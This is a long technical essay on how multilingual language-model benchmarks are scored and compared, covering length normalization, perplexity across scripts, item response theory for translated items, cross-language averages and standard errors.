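| Option | Characters | Raw score | Score per character | Log-probability without the question | PMI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint it | 8 | −9 | −1.13 | −12 | 3 |
| Glue a rubber patch over the hole | 33 | −16 | −0.48 | −30 | 14 |

"Paint it" has the highest raw score, but the patch scores highest under both corrections. The model's probabilities don't change, so whether its answer is marked correct depends on the scoring formula.

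Correcting scores for answer length can bias a model differently across translations of the same yes-or-no questions. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for English tests, leaves out length corrections for such questions, noting that some models scored slightly better with them only because "yes" has one more character than "no". If a model assigns both answers the same probability, dividing each answer's log-probability by its length in characters favours the longer one. That is "yes" in English but "nein" in German, while "oui" and "non" tie in French.

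The score also depends on the unit of length it is divided by. Dividing by the number of tokens makes it depend on the tokenizer, as *Beyond Metrics* (2024) explains, so two models that give every text the same probability can still choose different options. Dividing by characters or bytes avoids this. Sources disagree on which of the two the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used evaluation program, uses for its normalized score. *OLMES* reports characters, while *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian test suite, reports bytes. For English the two counts are almost always equal, but a Khmer character typically takes three bytes. Suppose a Khmer item has the options "Wi-Fi", with 5 characters and a raw score of −6, and a Khmer phrase of 10 characters with a raw score of −15. Per character, "Wi-Fi" wins with −1.2 against −1.5. Per byte, the Khmer phrase wins with −0.5 against −1.2.

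No length correction is best for every task and language. *Evalita-LLM* found that normalized accuracy was lower than raw accuracy for most models on some Italian tasks whose options differed slightly in length. *DCAD-2000* (2025) reports that the best choice depends on the language rather than the task, and recommends taking the higher of the character-based and token-based accuracies. This is convenient for tracking one model's training, but it makes comparisons between languages worse because taking the higher score raises some languages' results more than others'.

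A common alternative is to list the options in the prompt and compare only the probabilities of their letters. The length of the options then hardly matters, but the model must be able to answer with a letter, and small models often can't. How the evaluation program handles the space before the letter also has an effect. It can end the prompt with a space and look for "B", or end the prompt at the colon and look for a single token that combines the space and the "B". *Mind the Gap* (2025), which is not Peter and colleagues' similarly titled study of MGSM, notes that research papers and evaluation programs differ on this. It tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU in six languages.

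| Language | Separate space | Space and letter together | Gap to English, separate | Gap to English, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.5 | 63.9 | | |
| Spanish | 54.0 | 56.5 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| German | 52.9 | 55.2 | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| French | 53.2 | 56.3 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Chinese | 47.6 | 51.9 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Hindi | 41.8 | 45.5 | 19.7 | 18.4 |

All the scores rise by 2 to 4 points, so most of the effect cancels when comparing two languages using the same program. If the English score comes from one program and the Chinese score from another, the gap could be anywhere from 9.6 to 16.3 points. On the English test, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct ranked first of 15 models with the separate space, while Qwen 2.5 72B ranked first with the combined token.

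### Probabilities or written answers

Written answers are closer to how people use a model, and they let it work through a problem before choosing. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering on the English MMLU, its score rose from 63.9% to 70.1%, and the effect of the space shrank to half a point. Written answers can also be scored for the many commercial models that don't provide the probabilities needed for log-likelihood scoring. But the results depend on token limits and on answer extraction, such as the rules for reading numbers that lowered GPT-5's French score on MGSM.

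Some benchmarks therefore use both methods. *Global PIQA* scores models without instruction tuning on the probability they assign to each solution, divided by the solution's length in bytes, and has instruction-tuned models write an answer of up to 2,048 tokens. Each kind of model gets a task it can do, but differences in score between tuned and untuned models come partly from the scoring method.

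The choice of set-up can nearly reverse a ranking even among similar models. Qian and colleagues compared six Norwegian models of 2 billion parameters that differed only in their training text. One set-up scored the full text of each option, without a length correction, and counted correct answers. The other listed the options with letters, divided by length and used the probability of the correct answer. The two set-ups also rescaled and averaged the task scores differently. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was −0.6, so 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order, and the top model in one ranking came last in the other.

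Because so many settings changed at once, this result doesn't show how much the scoring rule contributed. But a developer choosing training text for a Norwegian model would have drawn opposite conclusions from the same test questions. Qian and colleagues then looked for set-ups whose scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. For small models, scoring the full text of the options did better than other formats in 76% of comparisons, while using letters did so in only 20%. For three larger models, the figures were 61% and 38%. A format that suits a small model early in training may be a poor choice for a large one.

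Programming errors add to these differences. The first version of HELM Arabic left out the passages that some questions in two of its test sets referred to. Mai and colleagues reported the bug in June 2026, and correcting it changed some scores slightly.

### Comparing probabilities across languages

Researchers also use probabilities without any questions, to measure how well a model predicts ordinary text. If a model finds a text less surprising in English than in Chinese, it might seem to know English better. The usual measures divide the total surprise, the negative log-likelihood of the text, by its length. Perplexity uses the average per token, and bits per character and bits per byte use the other two units. For a text with a total of $B$ bits, $n$ tokens, $c$ characters and $b$ bytes,

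$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{B/n} \qquad \text{bits per character} = B/c \qquad \text{bits per byte} = B/b$$

Lower values are supposed to be better. But suppose that a model predicts a sentence and its translations equally well, at 96 bits each:

| Language | Characters | Bytes | Tokens | Bits per character | Bits per byte | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60 | 60 | 12 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 256 |
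| Chinese | 16 | 48 | 16 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 64 |
| Russian | 64 | 120 | 48 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 4 |

Chinese looks worst per character and per byte because its script is compact. Russian looks best on all three measures. Its perplexity is especially low because the tokenizer splits it into many small pieces, and the rest of a word is often easy to guess after the first piece.

*Apples to Apples?* (August 2026) tested how strongly such effects shape real rankings, using 50 small models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. Each model learned its language from that language's part of a parallel collection, so all the models saw the same content. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the length of the FLORES-200 test text, counted in the unit that the measure divides by.

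| Measure | Divides by | Correlation with that length |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per character | Characters | −0.81 |
| Bits per byte | Bytes | −0.94 |
| Perplexity | Tokens | −0.93 |

The longer the text in a given unit, the better the model appeared. The undivided total over parallel sentences had correlations of only −0.38 with characters, 0.14 with bytes and −0.19 with tokens, none statistically significant. The total depends less on length because the content is the same in every language, and splitting a word into more pieces doesn't by itself make the whole word more or less surprising. But ten languages are too few to rule out a moderate correlation with the number of characters.

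The pattern also appears in BLOOM, an open multilingual model whose developers published the make-up of its training data. Russian had the best perplexity of four languages despite making up little of that data. Chinese, the second most common language in the data, had the worst bits per character and per byte. Only the total ranked the languages by how much training data they had.

Totals still depend on the translation, since a wordier version gives the model more to predict. When *Apples to Apples?* compared English with two independent German translations, English had the lower total in every case, and the order was stable once the sample reached about 500 sentences. The paper acknowledges that languages may also differ in how much information they express for the same content, so a higher total doesn't always mean a weaker model.

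None of these experiments measured accuracy on a task, and a model that predicts Thai text well may still be bad at solving problems in Thai. The biases also don't carry over directly to multiple-choice accuracy, because the program compares options within one item, usually in one script. A compact script or an inefficient tokenizer therefore affects all the options about equally. The biases reappear when researchers report the probability of the correct answer instead of the share of correct answers. Qian and colleagues recommend dividing that probability by length in characters to follow a model's training in a single language. Using this measure to compare Norwegian with Chinese would introduce the same bias as bits per character.

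## Whether translated items keep their difficulty

An item can keep its meaning and its answer in translation and still become harder or easier, for example because a rare word replaces a common one. School tests that compare countries have faced this problem for decades. The National Academies' *Methodological Advances in Cross-National Surveys of Educational Achievement* (2002) describes a mathematics test whose translators in one country simplified the language by one grade level. A reader checking for mistranslations might not notice such a change, but the test takers' answers can reveal it. Testing agencies analyze these answers with item response theory (IRT).

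### Ability and difficulty on one scale

IRT puts test takers and items on the same scale. In its simplest form, the chance that model $m$ solves item $i$ depends only on the model's ability $\theta_m$ and the item's difficulty $b_i$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_m - b_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

If ability equals an item's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and 95% if it is three units higher. These units are called logits, and each one multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. A program estimates the abilities and difficulties by searching for the values that best fit a table of right and wrong answers.

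The two-parameter version of the formula multiplies $\theta_m - b_i$ by the item's discrimination, $a_i$, which measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. For a model one logit above the item's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 62% if $a_i$ is 0.5 and 88% if it is 2. The three-parameter version adds a guessing level, which is a very weak model's chance of answering correctly. This is often around 25% for an item with four options.

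A model's chance of answering an item correctly depends only on the difference between its ability and the item's difficulty, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves that chance unchanged. Therefore, if researchers estimate the English and Thai scales separately, the two scales have no common zero. The estimation software usually sets the average ability to about zero in each language, so if the models are weaker in Thai, every Thai item appears more difficult than it would on the English scale.

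### Shifted items and anchors

Differential item functioning (DIF) means that an item is harder or easier in one language than the overall difference between the languages explains. To measure that overall difference, researchers use anchor items, which they assume have kept their difficulty. In this invented example, the anchors are 0.60 logits harder in Thai on average:

| Item | Difficulty in English | Difficulty in Thai | Difference | Difference minus 0.60 |
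|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | −1.00 | −0.45 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Anchor 2 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Anchor 3 | 1.10 | 1.70 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Tested item | 0.00 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.14 |

The tested item is 1.14 logits harder in Thai than it would be if its difficulty had shifted only as much as that of the anchors. A model that would otherwise have a 50% chance of solving it has a chance of about 24%.

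A differential item functioning (DIF) analysis measures each item's difficulty relative to the anchor items, so it can't detect a translation effect that makes every item, anchors included, harder by the same amount. It can identify items whose difficulty changed more or less than the rest, but it can't determine how much of the score gap between two languages comes from the test.

### How PISA handles the problem

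The best-known international school test is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs for 15-year-olds. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025.

For the 2022 round, the OECD prepared most of the material in both English and French. Each country was supposed to have two people translate it independently and a third reconcile their versions. Verifiers from outside the country's team then compared the result with the sources. A second source language can clarify an ambiguous phrase. The German translator of MGSM who turned "every second glass" into "each additional glass" might have noticed the problem if they had also had a French version with "un verre sur deux" (one glass in two).

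cApStAn (2019), a company that checks translated tests, counted 5,380 verifier comments on 42 national versions in PISA's 2006 field trial, about 128 per version.

After the test, statisticians look for items whose difficulty still changed between languages. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) describes a two-parameter analysis that starts with one difficulty value and one discrimination value for each item, shared by all countries and languages. For each language group within a country, the analysts compare the share of correct answers at each level of ability with the share these values predict. If the difference exceeds a threshold, they estimate separate values for that item in that group.

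Items are seldom removed altogether. The OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?* explains that an item given separate values for one group still helps to measure that group's students, but no longer links them to the international scale. In mathematics, 115 of the 125 groups kept the common values for more than 85% of the items. In reading, about 40% of the items needed separate values in Viet Nam. The OECD could not establish a strong link to the international scale, so it published the Vietnamese reading scores with a warning.

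### The same analysis with language models

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied IRT to two translated benchmarks. They tested 102 models on all 250 MGSM problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 Global MMLU items in each of seven languages. All were open, instruction-tuned models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, chosen because they ranked high on a public leaderboard. They fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter versions of IRT separately in each language and, for Global MMLU, in each of six subject areas.

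They then compared the order of the items across languages. The table gives the average rank correlation over all pairs of languages, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Item property | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (one-parameter version) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Guessing level (three-parameter version) | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination (two-parameter version) | 0.10 | about 0.10 |

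An item that is hard in one language tends to be hard in another, but with many exceptions. Agreement on difficulty was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Discrimination hardly carries over between languages. Random error explains little of this, because discrimination estimates from two random halves of the MGSM models agreed much better within the same language (0.61).

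Dhar and colleagues also removed the Indo-European languages to check whether closely related languages inflate the agreement. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among several rankings, rose from 0.544 to 0.560 on MGSM, but W tends to be higher when there are fewer rankings. Unrelated rankings give about 0.09 with 11 languages and 0.20 with five. When W is converted to an average correlation, agreement falls from 0.50 to 0.45 on MGSM and from 0.52 to 0.41 on Global MMLU. The related languages therefore raised the agreement somewhat, but much of it remains without them.

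The researchers used the one-parameter version for the DIF test. Their anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. They tested the remaining items against English and corrected for the large number of tests.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items that shifted, average over languages | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Lowest language | 34.2% | 21.0% (Spanish) |
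| Highest language | 63.1% (Swahili and Telugu) | 69.1% (Swahili) |
| Average size of shift, in either direction | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

The Global MMLU average depends heavily on Swahili. The other five languages range from 21% to 27% and average 24%. The MGSM figure leaves out the 63 anchors, which are the most stable items. If none of the anchors shifted, then on average about 90 of all 250 problems did, or 36%.

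These rates are much higher than the share of items that need separate values in most PISA groups, but the two are hard to compare. PISA's items have already been through verification and a field trial. Its analysts also flag items by the size of the misfit, whereas Dhar and colleagues flag any statistically significant shift.

The results by subject also conflict. Item difficulty agreed better across languages in science and medicine (0.59) than in the other subjects (0.49), and Dhar and colleagues conclude that science items are more stable in translation. But in the DIF test, science, technology and mathematics had the highest share of shifted items (45.1%), and the humanities had the lowest (23.5%). The average shift was also larger in the science group, so a test maker should not assume that its items need less checking.

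### How far to trust the shift rates

The significance test treats the models as independent samples, but developers often fine-tune several models from the same base model, and these tend to make the same mistakes. A hundred related models may provide no more evidence than a few dozen unrelated ones, in which case too many shifts in difficulty will appear significant.

One result suggests that the models answered many Global MMLU items alike. When Dhar and colleagues kept only the half of the items that were most informative under the one-parameter version, the median rank correlation with the full test was 1.000. This would be expected if nearly all the models got the same result on each discarded item, since those items could not affect the ranking. The models may have answered alike because their training was similar or because the items were very easy.

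The one-parameter version adds another uncertainty because it assumes that all items discriminate equally well. Suppose an item's difficulty is one logit above an average model's ability in both languages, but its discrimination is 2 in English and 1 in Thai. The average model then has a 12% chance of answering correctly in English and a 27% chance in Thai. In the one-parameter version, this would appear as a drop in difficulty of about one logit. Since discrimination varied so much between languages, some of the reported shifts in difficulty may reflect differences in discrimination instead.

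The DIF test supports the claim that many items change in difficulty by different amounts. Dhar and colleagues also take their results as evidence that the instability belongs to particular items and not to a language as a whole, but the test cannot establish this because the anchors remove the language-wide difference before testing begins.

### Translation, parsing or training

An item's difficulty can shift even when the translation is good. If the rule for extracting answers reads "2.000" as 2, only the problems with large answers become harder in French. A model that has seldom seen the Telugu word for "dozen" fails the problems that contain it. If models have memorized some of the English problems, those become easier only in English, which would look like a shift in all ten other languages because the researchers compared each of them with English.

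Dhar and colleagues probably used a version of MGSM that contained the known faults. They cite the original benchmark and say they used the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, where *Multilingual Grade School Math Benchmark (MGSM)* offers the original human translations. They don't mention the corrected version. They ran the models with version 0.4.10 of the LM Evaluation Harness but don't say how it extracted answers or which prompt they used. According to the release notes of EleutherAI's *lm-evaluation-harness*, a change in how an earlier version read MGSM answers raised an English score from 0 to 50%.

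Known translation errors are too few to explain most of the difficulty shifts in Swahili. Peter and colleagues tested 11 models with the improved extraction rule and found that correcting the problems raised Swahili scores by 3.2 to 7.2 points, or 8 to 18 problems. Dhar and colleagues found shifts in 118 Swahili problems. Strong models should also fail a problem that has lost a necessary fact, but GPT-5 failed only 12 of the 250 Swahili problems in the released version. Most of the shifts therefore probably occur because small models have trouble reading Swahili. Correct but unusual wording in the translation may also contribute.

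Faulty items may matter more in Telugu, where the same corrections raised scores by 4.8 to 9.6 points. *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation* checked recent French and Telugu test sets by hand and also found errors in both. Revising the test sets changed some models' scores by almost 10%.

The right remedy depends on why an item's difficulty shifted. Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating shifted items or removing them. Retranslation helps only if the original translation was faulty, and removing items that small models find hard in Swahili would hide a real weakness in those models. Repeating the analysis on MGSM-Rev2, with an extraction rule that handles each language's number formats, would show how many shifts disappear once the known faults are fixed. The results also may not hold for larger models, which solve nearly every MGSM problem in every language, leaving few differences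 in difficulty to measure.

### Short versions of a benchmark

Running a large benchmark in dozens of languages is expensive, so researchers look for a smaller set of items that ranks models in the same order. IRT offers a way to choose them. In the one-parameter version, an item's information, meaning how much it helps to locate a model's ability, is

$$I = P(1 - P)$$

An item's information is highest, at 0.25, when the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and falls to 0.09 at 90%, so an item that almost every model solves contributes little to a ranking. An item that is informative in English may be less informative in another language. If a shift of 1.14 logits lowers the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 24%, the information falls from 0.25 to 0.18. With a shift of 2.67 logits, the average size for Swahili on Global MMLU, it falls to 0.06.

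Dhar and colleagues chose the most informative half of the items in one language and used them to rank models in another. They fitted the formulas on 80% of the models and ranked the remaining 20 or so. The table gives the median rank correlation between these rankings and those from the full test in the second language.

| How the items were chosen | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter version | 0.949 | 0.877 |
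| Two-parameter version | 0.962 | 0.777 |
| Three-parameter version | 0.959 | 0.729 |
| At random | about 0.96 | about 0.70 |

On MGSM, choosing items by IRT in another language was no better than choosing them at random. On Global MMLU, one-parameter IRT was clearly better than random selection, but the versions that also use discrimination lost much of that advantage. Choosing items by the share of models that solved them worked as well as one-parameter IRT, with correlations of 0.954 and 0.879, so test makers don't need IRT for this. All of these correlations are somewhat inflated because the short test makes up half of the full test.

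A short version that ranks models well within a language can still distort the gaps between their scores in different languages. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving a typical item in English and an 80% chance in Thai, and the short version keeps items that are 1.5 logits harder than average in English. If item difficulties vary equally in the two languages and correlate at 0.5, close to the average that Dhar and colleagues found, those items are on average only 0.75 logits harder than the average Thai item. Ignoring the spread around these averages, the model's chances become 67% in English and 65% in Thai. The gap shrinks from 10 points to about 1, although the model's Thai is no better.

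Choosing the most informative items has a similar effect when most of the benchmark is easy in English, because the items that half the models fail are then among the harder ones. On Global MMLU, scores on the chosen items were 6.5 points lower on average, even in the language used to choose them. A random selection of items, the same in every language, does not favor one language in this way. It measures the gaps between languages less precisely than the full test does, but it does not systematically shrink or widen them.

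## Averages across languages and statistical uncertainty

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% across 42 languages on Global MMLU, up from 93.6% for the earlier Claude Fable 5. That 0.4-point gain could, for example, come from a small improvement in every language, or from an improvement of about 17 points in one language and no change in the other 41. Someone who needs the model for Yoruba can't tell from the average whether the new version is better or worse in that language.

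### From many scores to one

An average over languages is a weighted sum, $\sum_l w_l s_l$, where $s_l$ is the score in language $l$ and the weights $w_l$ add up to 1. With equal weights, every language counts the same, however many people speak it. If the weights are instead proportional to the number of speakers, each speaker counts equally and a few large languages largely determine the average. The choice of languages and weights can therefore determine which of two models comes first.

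| | Share of speakers | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 95 | 88 |
| Spanish | 20% | 93 | 87 |
| Hindi | 20% | 88 | 85 |
| Swahili | 6% | 74 | 80 |
| Yoruba | 4% | 55 | 72 |
| Equal average without Yoruba | | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| Equal average of all five | | 81.0 | 82.4 |
| Speaker-weighted average of all five | | 90.3 | 86.1 |

R leads by 2.5 points on the first four languages. Adding Yoruba puts S ahead by 1.4 points. Weighting the languages by number of speakers puts R ahead again, by more than four points. These weights also depend on who counts as a speaker. Including people who learned English as a second language gives English more weight, although many of them might prefer to use a model in their first language.

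A language missing from a test has a weight of zero in the average. If R's developer published only the first four scores and S's developer published all five, R would seem to lead by 87.5 to 82.4. Comparing only the languages that both developers report corrects this, but it often removes the languages in which models are weakest.

Most languages are largely absent from existing evaluations, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The brief notes that AI developers recognized the need for evaluations in under-represented languages when they signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments in February 2026. Wu and colleagues excluded English-only benchmarks from their review, but English was still the most frequent language in the collection, with Chinese, Spanish, French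 and German also near the top.

Published rankings also change with the set of languages. In the *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the highest average across all languages at 93, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 92. In English alone, Claude Opus 4.6 is first with 95. Chance could explain differences this small, but a reader choosing the top-ranked model would pick a different one from each list.

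Tests with more items can count for more in an overall score, even when no weights are stated. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test with 9,000 items and 50% on a test with 1,000. Pooling all the items gives 86%, while averaging the two scores gives 70%. For HELM Arabic, Mai and colleagues drew at most 1,000 random items from each subset to reduce such imbalances. The smaller sample makes each score less precise, with a margin of error of about two points for 90% accuracy on 1,000 items.

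### Absolute gap, relative gap and worst language

The absolute gap is the language gap in points, measured against one language or the average of several. The relative gap is the absolute gap divided by the English score. The table shows both gaps for R, S and a weaker model, T, which scores 60 in English and 54, 48, 40 and 34 in the other four languages.

| | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outside English | 77.5 | 81.0 | 44.0 |
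| Absolute gap | 17.5 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Relative gap | 18.4% | 8.0% | 26.7% |
| Worst-language score | 55 | 72 | 34 |

T has a smaller absolute gap than R, but it also has a lower English score, and it loses more than a quarter of that score while R loses less than a fifth. Neither the absolute nor the relative gap is a good guide to which model to use. S's gaps are small partly because its English score is lower than R's, and R is the better choice for Spanish.

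For scores close to 100%, the number of errors is often more informative than the absolute or relative gap. R scores 95% in English and 93% in Spanish, a relative gap of about 2%, but it makes 40% more errors in Spanish.

The worst-language score can show a weakness that an average hides. However, it depends on a single language, so one badly translated set of items can determine it. Chance also tends to make it too low. If a model had a 90% chance of solving each of 250 items in all 11 languages, and its errors were independent, its lowest score would average about 87%.

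Averages can also be a misleading target for researchers shortening a benchmark. Wei (2026), in *Beyond Scores and Rankings*, compared methods for shortening eight multilingual benchmarks. The methods that best preserved the ranking of models did not necessarily best identify each model's weak areas. Wei's own method, which spreads the selected items across groups of capabilities, found more of each model's three weakest areas than the best competing method did, by 3.9 percentage points with 5% of the items and 9.0 points with 10%.

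### Tasks with different chance levels

A score of 50% is no better than guessing on a two-option task, but it is a real achievement on a test where the model has to produce a number. Averaging such scores directly mixes different scales. The usual correction sets guessing to 0 and a perfect score to 1. If $s$ is the score and $c$ the score expected from guessing,

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

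| Task | Chance level | Corrected value of a 70% score | Corrected value of one extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical answer (MGSM) | about 0% | 0.70 | 0.010 |
| Four options (Belebele, MMLU) | 25% | 0.60 | 0.013 |
| NLI, three labels | 33.3% | 0.55 | 0.015 |
| Two options (XCOPA) | 50% | 0.40 | 0.020 |

Correcting for chance never changes the order of models within one task, but it can change their order when scores are averaged across tasks. Suppose one model scores 85% on a two-option task and 60% on a four-option task, and another scores 75% and 72%. The second model has the higher raw average, 73.5% to 72.5%. After correction, the first leads 0.58 to 0.56, because the correction gives more weight to each point on the two-option task, and therefore also to the noise in that task's score.

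The correction also changes how results on the two *Global PIQA* sets compare. The best Lingala scores, 92% on the four-option parallel set and 72% on the two-option local set, become 0.89 and 0.44, so the difference between them more than doubles. The best Ekpeye scores, 33% and 65%, become 0.11 and 0.30.

Correcting for chance also changes the relative gaps. If R and T had taken a four-option test, R's above-chance score would be 25% lower outside English than in English, and T's would be 46% lower. Without the correction, the drops were 18% and 27%.

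The formula assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options when it does not know the answer. But a model can score above chance without knowing the answer if it can rule out one option, and below chance if the marking program cannot read its replies. For example, Gemma 7B's 17.0% on English sentence pairs corrects to about −0.25. Negative scores like this should remain visible when results are averaged.

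### The standard error of a score

A model that scores 90% on 250 problems would probably score slightly differently on another 250 of the same kind. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For items marked right or wrong, with accuracy $p$ and $n$ independent items, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 250 items, the standard error is 1.9 points at 90% accuracy and 0.9 points at 98%. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 86.3% to 93.7% at 90% accuracy and from 96.3% to 99.7% at 98%. The formula fails for a perfect score, where it gives a standard error of zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all 250 corrected French problems, but a model with a 98.8% chance of solving each one would also solve all 250 about one time in 20.

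*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical set of similar items. This is the right view for a claim about a model's mathematical ability in French. For a claim about these 250 problems only, the choice of items adds no uncertainty, and the only noise comes from the model, which may answer the same problem differently each time.

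Running the test several times reduces that second kind of noise. If a model answers each item $K$ times, the variance of its average score is

$$\frac{\text{variance between items} + (\text{variance within items})/K}{n}$$

In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the items, which makes the variance within items twice the variance between them. Answering each item twice then cuts the total variance by a third, but repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds, and reducing it further requires more items. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are, just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behavior and can increase the variance between items.

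Developers and researchers often leave these calculations out. *evalci* (2026), which presents a program for computing them, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported difference between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation programs report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true errors about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported ones.

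### Comparing models on the same items

When two models answer the same items, a comparison can ignore the items that both get right or both get wrong. Suppose that, of 250 problems, both models solve 223, both fail on 10, only model A solves 12, and only model B solves 5. A scores 94.0% and B scores 91.2%, a difference of 2.8 points.

If the models were equally good, each of the 17 problems on which they differ would be as likely to favor A as B, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5, in either direction, is

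$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{17}{12} + \binom{17}{13} + \dots + \binom{17}{17}}{2^{17}} = 2 \times \frac{9{,}402}{131{,}072} \approx 0.14$$

Equally good models would therefore produce a difference this large about one time in seven. The evidence that A is better is too weak to meet the usual threshold of 0.05. A split of 13 to 4 would just meet it, with $p = 0.049$.

Pairing the items also gives a more precise estimate of the difference than treating the two scores as unrelated. Miller gives the standard error as

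$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the models' results on the items. Here $r$ is 0.52 because both models tend to fail the same problems, and the standard error is 1.6 points. Ignoring the pairing would give 2.3 points. The improvement requires no extra testing, but it does require the results for each item, so a reader who has only two published averages can't calculate it.

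The same method works for one model's answers in English and Thai on a parallel benchmark, but not on a native benchmark, where the Thai items have no English counterparts. Comparing two models' language gaps involves four scores. If each had a standard error of 1.9 points and their errors were independent, the difference between the gaps would have a standard error of 3.8 points. Pairing usually reduces this error, but a difference of two or three points between language gaps on MGSM is still weak evidence that one model is more multilingual.

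Leaderboards also make it easy to compare many models at once. Six models form 15 pairs, so testing every pair in 11 languages takes 165 tests. If all the models were equally good, about eight of those tests would be expected to give p-values below 0.05 by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) analyzes six open models on 1,497 shared exam questions and concludes that claims about pairwise rankings are justified only if the analysis pairs results by question and corrects for the number of comparisons.

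### Why 2,750 answers are not 2,750 independent items

MGSM has 250 problems, each in 11 languages, for a total of 2,750 items. Treating these items as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points for an average of 90%. This is too small, because a model that fails a problem in German is more likely to fail the same problem in Thai. The 11 versions of a problem form a cluster and provide less information than 11 unrelated problems would.

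If $n$ is the number of problems, $m$ the number of languages and $\rho$ the correlation between results on two versions of the same problem, the effective number of independent items is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0$, the effective sample size is the full 2,750 items. With $\rho = 1$, a model gets the same result on a given problem in every language, so the effective sample size is only 250. Miller calculated the standard error for an Anthropic model on 2,500 MGSM items (250 problems in ten languages). It was 0.86 points when he treated the items as independent and 1.62 points when he accounted for the clusters. The ratio of the two implies a correlation of about 0.28.

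With 11 languages and the same correlation, the 2,750 items give about as much precision as 720 independent ones. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is then 1.1 points, rather than the 0.6 points it would be if all the items were independent. Even an unlimited number of languages would not raise the effective total above about 880 ($250/\rho$), so making the average much more precise requires new problems.

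This calculation treats the 11 languages as the only ones of interest. A claim about languages in general would also have to account for uncertainty from the choice of languages, which can be far larger. Adding one language lowered Model R's average by 6.5 points. Formulas for sampling error don't properly cover this uncertainty, because benchmark makers do not choose languages at random.

Questions that share a passage also form clusters, since a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that the effect of clustering varies greatly between English tests.

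| Test | Questions | Passages | Standard error, questions treated as independent | Standard error with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H only about three, which helps to explain the difference. Belebele has one or two per passage, so clustering should matter little within one language. But an average over all its variants covers 109,800 items based on only 488 passages, so all items based on the same passage, in any language, belong in one cluster. The equivalent cluster is the paragraph in XQuAD and the premise in XNLI.

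### What developers report in 2026

Anthropic reports results on two multilingual tests, Global MMLU and MILU (ten Indian languages and English). For both, it states the number of languages, the number of runs and the reasoning setting (adaptive thinking at maximum effort), and says that the models had no tools or custom system prompts.

| Model | Global MMLU, 42 languages, one run | MILU, 11 languages, five runs |
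|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |

The common settings make comparisons within each column reasonable. Sampling error on Global MMLU is also a minor concern. Even if each model's result on a question were the same in all 42 languages, the standard error with about 14,000 questions would be only 0.2 points. Claude Fable 5.1's lead over Claude Sonnet 5 is therefore well beyond chance, but its lead over Claude Fable 5 is harder to judge without paired results.

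Anthropic also gives no scores for individual languages, no prompt wording and no rule for extracting answers. For several other tests in the card, it shows confidence intervals or explains why its numbers differ from published ones, but it does neither for the multilingual tests. According to the card, safety filters sometimes passed a question to another model during the health tests. This might also have happened during the multilingual tests, since MMLU includes biology questions, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it could.

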